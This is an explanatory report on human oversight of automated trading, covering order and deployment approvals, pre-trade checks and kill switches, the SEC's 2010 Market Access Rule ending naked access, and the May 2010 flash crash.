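# Human oversight of automated trading: approval, monitoring and competitive pressure

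## Where people stand in automated trading

In automated trading, software decides whether, when, at what price or in what size to send an order, with little or no human intervention. Banks, fund managers, brokers and specialist trading firms use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites an estimate that algorithmic trading grew from 30% of US stock trading in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, now regards professional trading without computer algorithms as an exception.

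People still have some control over automated trading, though mostly not over individual trades. The Chicago Fed points out that they decide how to build and test the programs, when to switch them on and off, and who may use them. How useful those decisions are depends on the stage of an order at which people make them, and on whether they have time to make them properly.

An older term, program trading, has two meanings. The New York Stock Exchange used it for buying or selling a basket of at least 15 stocks worth $1 million or more in total. Mondo Visione's *Program trading averaged 43.6 percent of NYSE volume* reports that trading of this kind averaged 633.7 million shares a day, or 43.6% of the exchange's volume, in one week of December 2002. Many people also use the term for any trading by computer program, for which "automated trading" is the clearer name. The two meanings overlap,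 but a person can choose a basket of stocks by hand, and a computer program may trade only one stock, so the 43.6% doesn't measure how much trading ran without people.

### From the decision to the exchange

*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the route that a large investor's order takes. It uses a big US broker's data on orders that 961 institutions sent to four of the broker's algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The average order was for $287,000 of shares, and the algorithm had 84 minutes to trade it.

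An order of that size begins when a portfolio manager decides that a fund should buy the shares. The manager enters the order in the firm's order management system, which tracks positions and cash and sends instructions to the trading desk. The order waits there for checks against the firm's rules and the regulators'. At this stage the manager can still withdraw it, and a compliance officer can object.

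It then moves to the execution management system, the trader's screen for market data and for sending orders to brokers. The trader picks one of the broker's algorithms and sets its start and end times, worst acceptable price, and maximum share of the market's volume. This is ordinarily the last point at which someone consents to the trade as a whole. Some firms join the two systems, which cuts errors and saves time but may also remove a handover at which a second person would have looked at the order.

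The broker receives a parent order, which is the whole amount the fund wants to trade. The algorithm splits it into child orders, the smaller orders that go to market, and sets each one's price, how long it stays open and whether other traders can see it. In Beason and Wahal's data, 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or about 130 for each parent order. That is one every 39 seconds over 84 minutes. A trader could follow one parent order at that pace, but not fifty at once.

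A router then sends each child order to an exchange or another trading venue. Simple routers only pick the destination, but "smart" routers also change other features of the order, so ESMA counts smart routing as algorithmic trading.

Before an order leaves the firm, it must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on things like price, size and the firm's total position. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten trading firms and found that many run these checks on an internal server, so an order in breach cannot get past the firm's own gateway. People mostly influence this stage indirectly, through limits they set earlier. The exception is the soft block, a warning that the trader can override, unlike a hard block, which stops the order regardless.

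A limit on child orders alone can miss an error in the parent order. If the trader types $287 million instead of $287,000 and the algorithm splits the order into 130 pieces, each piece is about $2.2 million, and a $5 million limit on child orders would let them all through. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit both parent and child orders, and to check the running total in case the algorithm gets into a loop.

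At the exchange a computer matches the order with someone else's. The trader can watch the parent order, the child orders and the completed trades on screen, and can cancel whatever has not yet traded. Completed trades are much harder to undo, although some exchanges will cancel clearly erroneous ones.

A firm that trades its own money with its own programs may have no portfolio manager and no trader choosing bounds for each order, because the program reads market data and generates the orders itself. People then decide only whether to let the program run.

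### Four forms of oversight

Order approval is a person's consent to a particular order before it goes to market. It is the most intuitive form of control, but it works only if the person understands what they are approving. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley trader approved an order for 100,000 shares, but the tool they used multiplied quantities by 1,000 and sent an order for $10.8 billion instead of $10.8 million. The Chicago Fed reports that $875.3 million of stock had changed hands before the bank cancelled the rest.

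Deployment approval is consent to put a new or changed trading program into live use. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, outlines what this involves in *Algorithmic trading* (2018): a named owner for each algorithm, completed tests, and sign-off by the trading desk, risk management and the other control functions. The firms in the FCA's review tended to release programs slowly, and the better firms began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. One approval may cover millions of orders that nobody will read, so a mistake in it repeats until somebody notices.

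Real-time monitoring means watching live trading, with alerts, so that someone can step in while it is happening, because monitoring alone does not halt trading.

The power to stop is the authority and the means to halt trading already under way. A person who monitors trading may not have this power. The usual tool is a kill switch, a function that cancels outstanding orders at once for a whole firm or for one trader or program. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to have both manual and automatic ways to stop trading, and to require a person to restart it.

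Regulators and software companies often sort oversight arrangements by where the person stands in relation to "the loop". In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI that has four levels. *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a summary by the software vendor ipushpull, describes them. With a human in control, a person decides everything. With a human in the loop, the system acts only with a person's consent. With a human on the loop, the system runs while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the system in real time.

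A person who approves each order is in the loop, and a person who monitors trading and can stop it is on the loop. Approving a system's deployment fits neither label well, because nothing trades without that approval but the person who gave it may not be present when the trading happens. The labels also depend on the decision. The trader with the $287,000 order is in the loop for the parent order and at best on the loop for its 130 child orders. A firm that says it keeps a human in the loop therefore tells outsiders little unless it also says which decisions the human makes. ESMA reads the legal definition in a similar way, counting trading as algorithmic if an algorithm has set the price, timing or quantity, even when a trader authorises every order.

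The newest AI has not yet changed people's role much in professional markets. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, describes AI models as components of trading systems that people supervise and can override, with the models kept within limits that do not rely on AI. This is the industry's description of itself, but a Bank of England and FCA survey found a similar pattern. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

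Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

### What happens in ten seconds

Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, and the person on duty takes ten seconds to read the alert.

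1,000 orders per second × 10 seconds = 10,000 orders

All of these have gone out before the person has begun to think about what to do. The rate is realistic. In 2007 a trader at Credit Suisse changed the settings of an algorithm and set off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes, an average of 500 a second. Ten seconds is an optimistic assumption, because the person still has to tell a real fault from a false alarm, work out which program is responsible and find someone with the authority to stop it.

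The Chicago Fed also reports that a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to notice. The account comes from an exchange executive's conference remarks and doesn't name the firm, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The loss at Knight Capital, a US broker, is much better documented. The Chicago Fed's *Market Structure, Incentives and Fragility* (2014) puts it at $460 million in 40 minutes, or about $1.9 million every ten seconds.

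So a person has to set up an automatic safeguard beforehand to cover the first seconds, when people are too slow to respond. If an automatic limit stops the program after 200 orders, the person has 200 orders to review and can take ten minutes to decide whether to restart it. A program whose decisions get gradually worse over a week may never hit a limit on size or speed, but a person who looks carefully has plenty of time to catch the problem.

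### Three pressures to be first

Checks take time, and competitors may not wait. But people use "speed" for several kinds of rivalry, and these put different checks at risk.

One is the race to get an order to the exchange first. Many exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Traders work to cut latency, the delay between deciding to trade and the order reaching the exchange. According to the Chicago Fed, every 100 miles of distance adds about a thousandth of a second, and firms pay to put their computers in the same building as the exchange's. Pre-trade controls also add delay, which gives firms a reason to weaken or remove them. MF Global, a futures broker, had removed trade limits to speed up trading, and in February 2008 a rogue trader there lost $141.5 million. The missing limits were one of several failures in its risk systems.

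This race for speed has little effect on order approval or monitoring, since nobody was reading orders one by one at that speed anyway. The race also depends on the exchange's rules. The Chicago Fed noted in 2014 that some venues had given up strict first-come matching to narrow the gap between fast and slow traders.

A firm may also need software ready on the day a market opportunity opens. After a set of US rules on trading the same stock in several places took full effect in 2007, new venues entered the market and competed for orders with new fees and order types. A firm that wants the business from the first day must have working code by a date someone else has set. That deadline limits the weeks available for testing and review, which puts pressure on deployment approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns against relieving this pressure by splitting a significant change into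 several small ones that each get lighter testing.

Another pressure is the wish to offer customers a new tool before rivals do. Robinhood, a US retail broker, says that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for trading by AI agents since May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*. In a product like this, the customer's own approval of orders is the check most vulnerable to this pressure, because each request for consent is a small annoyance that a competitor could leave out. The number of accounts shows demand, but it is not evidence that Robinhood hurried or dropped a check.

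The same caution applies to any failure at a competitive firm. Blaming competition requires more specific evidence, such as a limit the firm removed to save time or a test it skipped to meet a deadline. The remedies also differ, since a fairer matching rule at the exchange would not ease the pressure of a launch deadline.

### Who pays when a check is missing

Firms often bear only part of the cost of their trading errors, which gives them less reason to keep worthwhile checks. In 2013, HanMag Securities, a South Korean broker, sent erroneous automated options orders and lost $43.8 million, more than twice its capital of $18.8 million. The Chicago Fed cites a report that the exchange covered the loss with cash from an emergency fund that its member brokers had set up.

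In an invented example, a check costs such a firm $300,000 a year in staff and slower orders, and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $43.8 million loss. The check saves the firm and the fund together an expected $438,000 a year, which is more than it costs. But the firm cannot lose more than its $18.8 million of capital, so its own expected loss is only $188,000 a year, and it would drop the check if it considered nothing else. Fines and the value of staying in business give the firm reason to keep the check, though less so if it is already struggling than if it has a profitable future.

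When a program or an AI agent trades in a customer's account, the customer bears any loss first. The broker that left out the check is affected only if the customer cannot pay, sues or leaves. A firm's failures can also harm traders who never dealt with it. Credit Suisse's message loop, for example, severely slowed traffic at the exchange for everyone. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by Knight Capital, warned of risks to the whole system from brokers with little capital and weak real-time controls that let clients trade under the broker's name.

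Clearing members are firms that settle trades with an exchange's clearinghouse and are financially responsible for the trades of customers who clear through them. A clearing member therefore has a reason to limit a customer's orders even when the customer has little reason to want limits. A customer competing to reach the exchange first will ask for the limits to be removed, and may move its business to a clearing member that agrees.

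## Brokers that let clients trade without checks, and the US rule that ended it

Until July 2011, a US broker could let a client send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without first checking the orders. Traders called this naked access. It is probably the clearest example of competition discouraging a check on automated trading. The check took time, the client was paying for speed, and another broker could always offer to skip it.

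### How an order could skip the broker's checks

US stock exchanges accept orders only from their members, who must be registered brokers. Everyone else has to trade through a member, and each order carries that broker's identifier. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), describes the possible routes in the release that adopted its Market Access Rule. With direct market access, the client's order passes through the broker's trading systems on its way to the exchange. With sponsored access, the order bypasses those systems and goes straight to the exchange, still under the broker's identifier. It may meet a filter on the way, such as one that the exchange runs for the broker. If it meets none, the client has naked, or "unfiltered", access. (Futures traders used the words differently. The Chicago Fed notes that they called the unfiltered kind "direct market access".)

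The broker was legally responsible for everything that traded under its identifier, whichever route the order took. But a broker that gave naked access had approved only the client, not the client's programs or orders. Once trading began, it might not know what the client was doing or have a reliable way to stop it. Some brokers took the client's word that it had controls of its own.

The SEC gives an example of what could go wrong in two minutes. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for 120 seconds:

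1,000 orders × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

This is the value of the orders. The loss would normally be much smaller, because some orders would not trade and the shares would keep most of their value. But a small broker might be unable to pay for even a fraction of the shares ordered.

The SEC also lists real errors. On 30 September 2008, many mistaken orders from one market participant sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%. In September 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The SEC uses both as examples of poor control over market access in general and does not say that either involved naked access.

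### Why brokers offered it

Sponsored access could keep a client's secret strategy out of the broker's systems and cut commissions. Exchanges gave discounts to members with high volume, so several small firms could trade under one broker's identifier and together reach a cheaper tier. A broker could offer most of these benefits with a filter in place, and removing the filter mainly let clients trade faster.

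An invented example shows how much that time might be worth. Two trading firms compete for 1,000 opportunities a day, each worth $5 to whoever gets there first. If both firms' orders pass through checks that take equally long, each firm wins half. If only one firm skips the check, it wins 900 of the 1,000. If both skip it, they are level again. The first firm's daily profit is then:

| | Rival's orders are checked | Rival's orders are unchecked |
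|---|---|---|
| Firm's orders are checked | $2,500 | $500 |
| Firm's orders are unchecked | $4,500 | $2,500 |

The firm makes $2,000 more a day by skipping the check, whatever its rival does. That is $500,000 over 250 trading days, which gives the firm a strong reason to change brokers.

Suppose the firm's broker earns $200,000 a year from it, and naked access would add a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss for the broker, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The broker would lose the client and the $200,000 if it insisted on the check, so it does better by giving in, which still leaves it $100,000 ahead on average. But once both firms have naked access, each is back to $2,500 a day, the brokers earn the same fees as before, and each broker has taken on a risk that benefits nobody. No broker can fix this alone, because it would lose its client if it brought back the check.

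Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and the SEC too warned that competition could force them to offer it. Clark and Ranjan's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012) reports that one broker had lost customers to brokers that offered naked access or "light access", meaning fewer checks. Their earlier paper, *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2011), reports that technology vendors knew of clearing members who might set no limits for direct-access customers because they were competing for business.

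Exchanges may also have encouraged naked access. In the Clark and Ranjan interviews, brokers complained that exchanges had promoted it after changing from member-owned organizations to for-profit companies. The accusation is plausible because an exchange earns more when fast firms trade more, but the brokers had their own quarrel with the exchanges.

It is unclear how common naked access was. The SEC took the usual figure, 38% of average daily volume in US stocks, from a December 2009 *Wall Street Journal* article that cited the research firm Aite Group. Lime Brokerage, a broker that served fast traders, told the SEC that estimates ran from 10% to 38% of trading, and that the share of orders was probably much higher. Aite also put all sponsored access at 50% of volume, so if both its figures are right, about three-quarters of sponsored trading went unchecked. A Nasdaq executive said in early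 2009 that sponsored access could be more than 15% of that exchange's volume. The 38% is therefore best read as the top of a wide range, though even 10% would have been a large share of US stock trading to leave without a broker's checks.

### How short the races are

The example above assumed that a tiny delay decides who wins. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured how small that delay is. They used about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in 2015.

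A race typically starts when news or a price change elsewhere makes a quote out of date. Fast firms try to trade against the quote while its owner tries to cancel it. Ordinary market data show only the orders that succeed, so they omit the losers of a race. The message data also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two firms went after the same quote at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and one failed.

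Shares in the 100 largest companies each had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move), but such races are worth an estimated $5 billion or so a year across the world's stock markets.

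A check that takes 30 millionths of a second would last several times as long as a typical race. The study covers London four years after the US rule took effect and measures races, not checks, so it cannot show what naked access was worth to a US firm in 2009. But it helps explain the clients' impatience. It also suggests that most investors had little to gain from skipping a check, since a few firms do nearly all the racing.

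### What firms told the Chicago Fed

Staff at the Chicago Fed held more than 30 interviews about the risks of high-speed trading, mostly with US firms, and published the results in 2011 and 2012. They spoke to nine firms that trade their own money, five brokers (some of them in futures), five exchanges, four clearing organisations and several technology vendors. *How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012) covers the clearing organisations.

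Out-of-control algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) reports that two of the four brokers with direct-access clients had experienced one, as had two-thirds of the trading firms and every exchange. Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, count six trading firms out of nine, but one of the six had been trading against another firm's faulty algorithm, so only five had seen their own programs go wrong. The samples are far too small to give a rate for the industry.

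All nine trading firms had pre-trade controls, but none applied every check to every strategy. Most used fewer checks on some strategies, and said they did so to reduce latency. A few also said they could alter old code and have it trading within minutes, which raises a separate concern about deployment approval. At one firm, a programmer fixing the fault behind one runaway algorithm introduced the bug that caused the next one.

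In the exchange interviews, Clark and Ranjan heard from an exchange that let market makers, firms that continuously quote prices to buy and sell, set their own pre-trade limits. Most set them so loosely that they gave no protection. Another exchange knew of trading firms that had no checks of their own and relied entirely on the exchange's. But an exchange sees only its own market, so it can't tell whether a firm that has sold a huge amount there has bought the same amount elsewhere. This makes it hard to set a sensible limit on the firm's total position.

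The brokers' incidents better illustrate the kind of fault the checks had to stop. In one from 2009, an exchange stopped acknowledging orders for almost two minutes, and a client's program responded by sending 999,000 orders, more than 8,000 a second. Exchange staff noticed, telephoned the firm and deleted the orders at its request. The exchange later limited the number of messages it would accept, so that stopping a similar fault would not depend on a phone call.

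In another incident, in October 2008, a trading firm was selling itself to a competitor, which asked it to switch off its risk system near the close as part of a test. The risk system had been blocking a fault that nobody knew about. Without it, the trading system bought $17–18 million of securities in 40 seconds. The firm couldn't meet its margin requirements, the deposits that cover possible losses, and its broker had to take over the positions. People can switch off a check for reasons unrelated to latency, and a check that blocks a fault unnoticed can make the trading system look more reliable than it is.

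Live monitoring at some brokers was also slow. One broker had bought a cheaper risk system that needed someone to refresh its data by hand and took five or six minutes to calculate clients' exposures. A program sending 1,000 orders a second would send at least 300,000 in that time.

### What the rule requires

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in January 2010. It received 47 comment letters, adopted the rule that November with small changes, and gave brokers until 14 July 2011 to comply. The rule applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a venue that matches orders without being an exchange. The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers had such access. The rule covers a broker's own trading as well as its clients', so it also covers orders that a customer's AI agent sends through the broker.

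The rule's financial controls require a broker to set a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed these limits, which makes them hard blocks in the terms used earlier. The broker chooses the amounts, and the rule requires only that they be "appropriate". The SEC expects the broker to look into the client's business and finances, write down its reasoning, and update the limits when circumstances change.

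Brokers must count a client's orders towards the limit as the client enters them. Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades, and cancelling a client's open orders once those trades had gone over the limit. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a dangerous position before anyone has counted the trades. But some strategies send many orders and complete very few, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC therefore allows a broker to discount open orders using a reasonable model of how many will trade, provided it keeps checking that the model is right. If a client has $10 million of open orders and the model expects 5% to trade, the broker might count $500,000 against the limit. The discount is sensible in normal conditions, but a faulty program's orders may not trade at the normal rate.

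A broker can also divide a client's limit among exchanges. In the SEC's example, a client with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The broker may not add the unused part of the limit at one exchange to the limit at another, because orders at each exchange have to be checked as if the client had used up its limits at all the others.

The rule also requires the broker's systems to reject orders that look like mistakes, either because their price or size is outside reasonable bounds or because they appear to be duplicates. The SEC gives the example of a typing error in which someone enters an order for 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. The rule also mentions checks "over a short period of time", which can catch the burst of orders from a program stuck in a loop.

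Duplicate orders are hard to define, because a fast trader may deliberately send nearly identical orders all day. The SEC accepts that the check for duplicates may be more tolerant for such a client than for ordinary investors. This seems unavoidable, but it means the check can be loosest for the clients who could mistakenly repeat an order the fastest.

The rule requires regulatory controls as well as financial ones. Brokers must block orders that break rules applying before a trade, such as those on trading halts, and orders for securities the client may not trade. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive a report of each completed trade immediately. They don't have to examine it for manipulation straight away, but they can no longer be unaware of what a client has traded.

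The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of all these checks. Before the rule, a broker could rely on controls that its client had built and could change. Now only the broker's staff may decide to adjust the checks, for example by raising a client's credit limit during the day. The broker may buy the software and have an outside company house and maintain it, as long as that company is independent of the client. Hedge funds objected that a client's own technology could be just as good. The SEC replied that a client that builds the controls is policing itself, however good the software is. Clients may still add stricter limits of their own.

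The one exception is that a broker may hand over some of the regulatory controls, such as watching for manipulation, to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The first broker needs a written contract and must keep reviewing how well the arrangement works. It can't hand over the credit limits or the checks for mistaken orders, and it remains responsible if the other broker fails to carry out the controls.

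Finally, the broker must review its controls regularly, with a documented review at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Lek Securities, a small broker, objected that few chief executives know much about computerised controls, so a firm would have to hire a consultant for $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC replied that specialists would do most of the work, and estimated that the chief executive would spend five hours a year on the task. Five hours is not enough to inspect a trading system, so the certificate mainly makes one senior person answerable. A trader who wants to remove a limit then has to consider that the chief executive has certified the limits as adequate.

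The rule mainly covers the orders that leave the broker, and much less the decision to run the program that produced them. It has no specific requirements for testing new trading software or approving its release, and it does not require a kill switch. That gap mattered in the SEC's first case under the rule, which followed Knight Capital's failure in August 2012.

### Latency, cost and fairness

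Almost everyone who wrote to the SEC supported the rule's general aim. The serious arguments were about who would lose from it.

Some commenters said the delay would put certain firms out of business. A committee of the American Bar Association argued that sending orders through a broker's risk systems would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. Jane Street, a trading firm, said small brokers could not afford their own fast connections to exchanges and used sponsored access to keep up with large brokers. On this view, banning naked access would reduce competition by favouring the biggest firms.

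The SEC conceded that the rule would probably increase latency and trading costs and reduce liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell, and that some small brokers might merge. It replied that the ban applied to all brokers and that protecting the market justified these effects. This was more a judgement than a calculation, since the SEC estimated brokers' compliance costs but did not quantify the delay or the losses that the rule would prevent.

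Commenters also disputed the SEC's estimates of compliance costs. The SEC expected a broker to spend $51,000 on average to upgrade its technology and $47,300 a year to maintain it, while commenters gave figures from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. Part of the disagreement comes from the SEC's use of an average. It assumed that 95% of brokers already had most of the necessary controls and that only 5% would need to build a system from scratch, at about $270,000 each. A broker whose business depended on naked access could therefore face costs well above the average.

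Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only naked access, because ordinary brokerage was less risky. But the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, pointed out that a rule for clients' orders alone would give the broker's own traders an advantage over its clients. The SEC agreed that both kinds of orders should face controls. Wedbush Securities argued that if certain filters applied to all orders, they would create no speed difference between firms, so firms would have no reason to avoid them.

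This is the best argument for a common rule, but the SEC's version is incomplete in this respect. Several firms, including Wedbush, wanted exchanges to run some of the checks. An exchange's check delays everyone on that exchange equally, so nobody can gain by changing brokers. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools but kept the main responsibility with the broker, which knows the client and bears the financial risk. That is reasonable because an exchange can't see a client's trading elsewhere, but it means some brokers' checks can take longer than others'.

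### Whether a common floor was enough

After the SEC announced the rule, one of the brokers in the Clark and Ranjan interviews gained customers who had had naked access through a competitor. Since every broker would now have to run some checks, these customers had begun to choose brokers on other grounds, such as connections to foreign exchanges. Two other brokers said the rule had made no difference to them. All of these interviews took place before brokers had to comply, so they record first reactions to the rule, not its long-run effects.

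In the invented example, the ban puts both trading firms back in the top left corner of the table, where each gets $2,500 a day. Neither can gain by asking its broker to drop the check, because brokers are not allowed to agree. But this assumes the two brokers' checks take equally long. If one takes 30 millionths of a second and the other takes 5, the client of the faster broker will win most of the races, and its rival will want to switch to that broker.

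Brokers therefore began to compete on how fast they could check an order. Some of this competition is harmless or even good, because a broker can speed up a check by improving the technology. Suppliers now sell pre-trade checks that run on specialised chips and advertise times of less than a millionth of a second. At that speed, a check is only a small part of a race that lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so there is far less reason to skip it than in 2009.

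A broker can also save time by checking less, and the Chicago Fed warned that some might. A concern raised in the broker interviews was that trading firms would go to the brokers with the fewest checks if regulators did not say exactly which ones they required. The rule names the kinds of check but sets no numerical limits. Looser limits stop fewer orders without making the checks faster, and an aggressive client may like that just as much as a gain in speed.

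Two of the SEC's later cases show that a broker could have controls and still break the rule. Wedbush, which had argued for common filters in 2010, admitted in November 2014 that it had broken the rule and paid $2.44 million. The SEC found that it had left the controls for much of its market-access business in its clients' hands, a practice the requirement of exclusive control was meant to end. Merrill Lynch, which had limits but set some of them far too high, paid $12.5 million in September 2016. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. The SEC linked Merrill's weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

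A limit like Merrill's could result from neglect as easily as from a wish to please fast clients, and its size alone doesn't show which. But the case does show that counting controls is a poor way to judge them. In futures, which have a separate regulator and rules, the trade body FIA surveyed its members and reported that they widely used best-practice risk controls. That may well be true, but Merrill could also have told such a survey that it had a limit on order size.

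## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: automatic pauses and human decisions

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next ten. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The order most often blamed came from a customer who wanted to sell, could afford to, and used an algorithm that followed the customer's instructions. It was not the kind of mistake that the Market Access Rule's checks would later have to catch. Much of the damage came afterwards, when other firms' safety systems paused their trading and staff had to decide whether to continue.

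The fullest account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, adds what trading firms told the SEC in interviews that summer.

### A sell order that followed volume

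A mutual fund group decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and share prices had been falling for hours.

The fund group's sell order on 6 May lacked the usual price limit and end time. The algorithm was set only to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. Within the previous year, the same fund group had carried out a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May. The CFTC and SEC do not explain why the fund group chose the simpler instruction, and nothing in their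 account suggests that it was hurrying to beat a rival.

Following volume is usually a cautious way to sell, because a busy market can absorb more. But volume also includes fast traders selling the same contracts to one another, which says little about how many people want to keep them. Suppose other trading comes to 30,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *n* times within the minute. The algorithm's sales per minute, *s*, then settle where

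*s* = 0.09 × (30,000 + *n* × *s*)

If each contract changes hands once, the algorithm sells about 3,000 a minute. If each changes hands five times, it sells 4,900 a minute, and if ten times, 27,000. Above 11 times, its sales keep growing. The real market did not follow this pattern exactly, but high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did pass contracts around in this way just before prices hit bottom.

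| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders and others buy the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell some 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange, CME, automatically pauses the E-mini for five seconds. |
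| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and then rises, but many individual shares keep falling. |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

Someone monitoring the E-mini would have struggled to see this coming, and a screen that showed only the best prices would have looked normal until very late. According to Berman, the number of buy orders close to the current price and the narrow gap between buying and selling prices stayed steady for most of the afternoon, while orders further away were disappearing. Buy orders at all prices fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and only about 1,000 a few minutes later.

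CME's pause was triggered by a function that detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. If each sale would set off the next and push the price too far, the exchange stops matching orders for a few seconds. Nobody at CME had to decide to pause trading, and the five seconds gave new buy orders time to arrive. The timing suggests that the pause stopped the fall, though prices might have been about to recover anyway.

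### Disputes about the cause

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, at roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, at about 7,000 a minute, so its own selling can't fully explain the fall. Berman replies that the order changed how other firms traded, and that this effect took several minutes to spread.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises some rival explanations. One study of E-mini trading records found that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. The data firm Nanex put more weight on delays in public price data and a flood of quotes. Berman replies that most firms supplying liquidity took their prices directly from the exchanges, so the delays had little effect on their trading. Berman also rejects the idea that high-frequency traders steadied the market. In shares, 17 of them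 took about as much liquidity as they provided that day, and they traded much less after 2:45.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. The CFTC said that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash, but also that he had switched off his main program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

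These disputes are mainly about the first fall, in futures. Many individual shares fell furthest after 2:45 p.m., when the E-mini was already recovering, and those falls had much more to do with how firms responded to their own automatic trading pauses.

### What staff had to decide

Many market makers and other liquidity providers had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set limit. Such a pause resembles a kill switch, except that market prices trigger it. Traders and risk managers then had to decide whether to restart the systems.

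The CFTC and SEC report that, when deciding whether to trade, staff at trading firms checked whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how close their firm was to its position and loss limits, and whether its systems could cope with the volume. Some feared that a disaster had happened that they had not yet heard about. Berman points out that a firm couldn't trade if the data were wrong, and might still not want to trade after confirming that they were right.

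Staff also had to consider that exchanges might cancel some trades later. Suppose a share that was worth $100 at 2:40 is collapsing, and a firm buys 10,000 shares at $39 on one exchange and sells them at $45 on another, for an apparent profit of $60,000. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 level. That would cancel the firm's purchase, at 61% down, but not its sale, at 55% down. The firm would still have to deliver 10,000 shares, and with the price back at $100 it would pay $1 million for shares it had sold for $450,000. During the crash nobody knew which trades the exchanges would cancel, so even a trade that looked safe could lead to a large loss.

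Firms took different amounts of time to return. The CFTC and SEC found that six of 12 high-frequency firms cut back after the market indexes hit bottom. Two largely stopped trading at about 2:47 and stayed out for the rest of the day, while the other four cut back sharply for one to 21 minutes. Since most prices had recovered by 3:00, a firm that spent 15 minutes on a careful review could easily come back after the crisis had ended.

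Some firms fell back on trading by hand. But volume had risen almost tenfold, so their traders could keep up with only a few of the shares they normally covered.

Other firms offered to buy fewer shares or bid lower prices, and many withdrew completely. The wholesalers that brokers use usually fill small investors' orders themselves, but they sent most of these orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. The only bids available for some sell orders were stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that market makers posted because they were required to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 p.m. prices.

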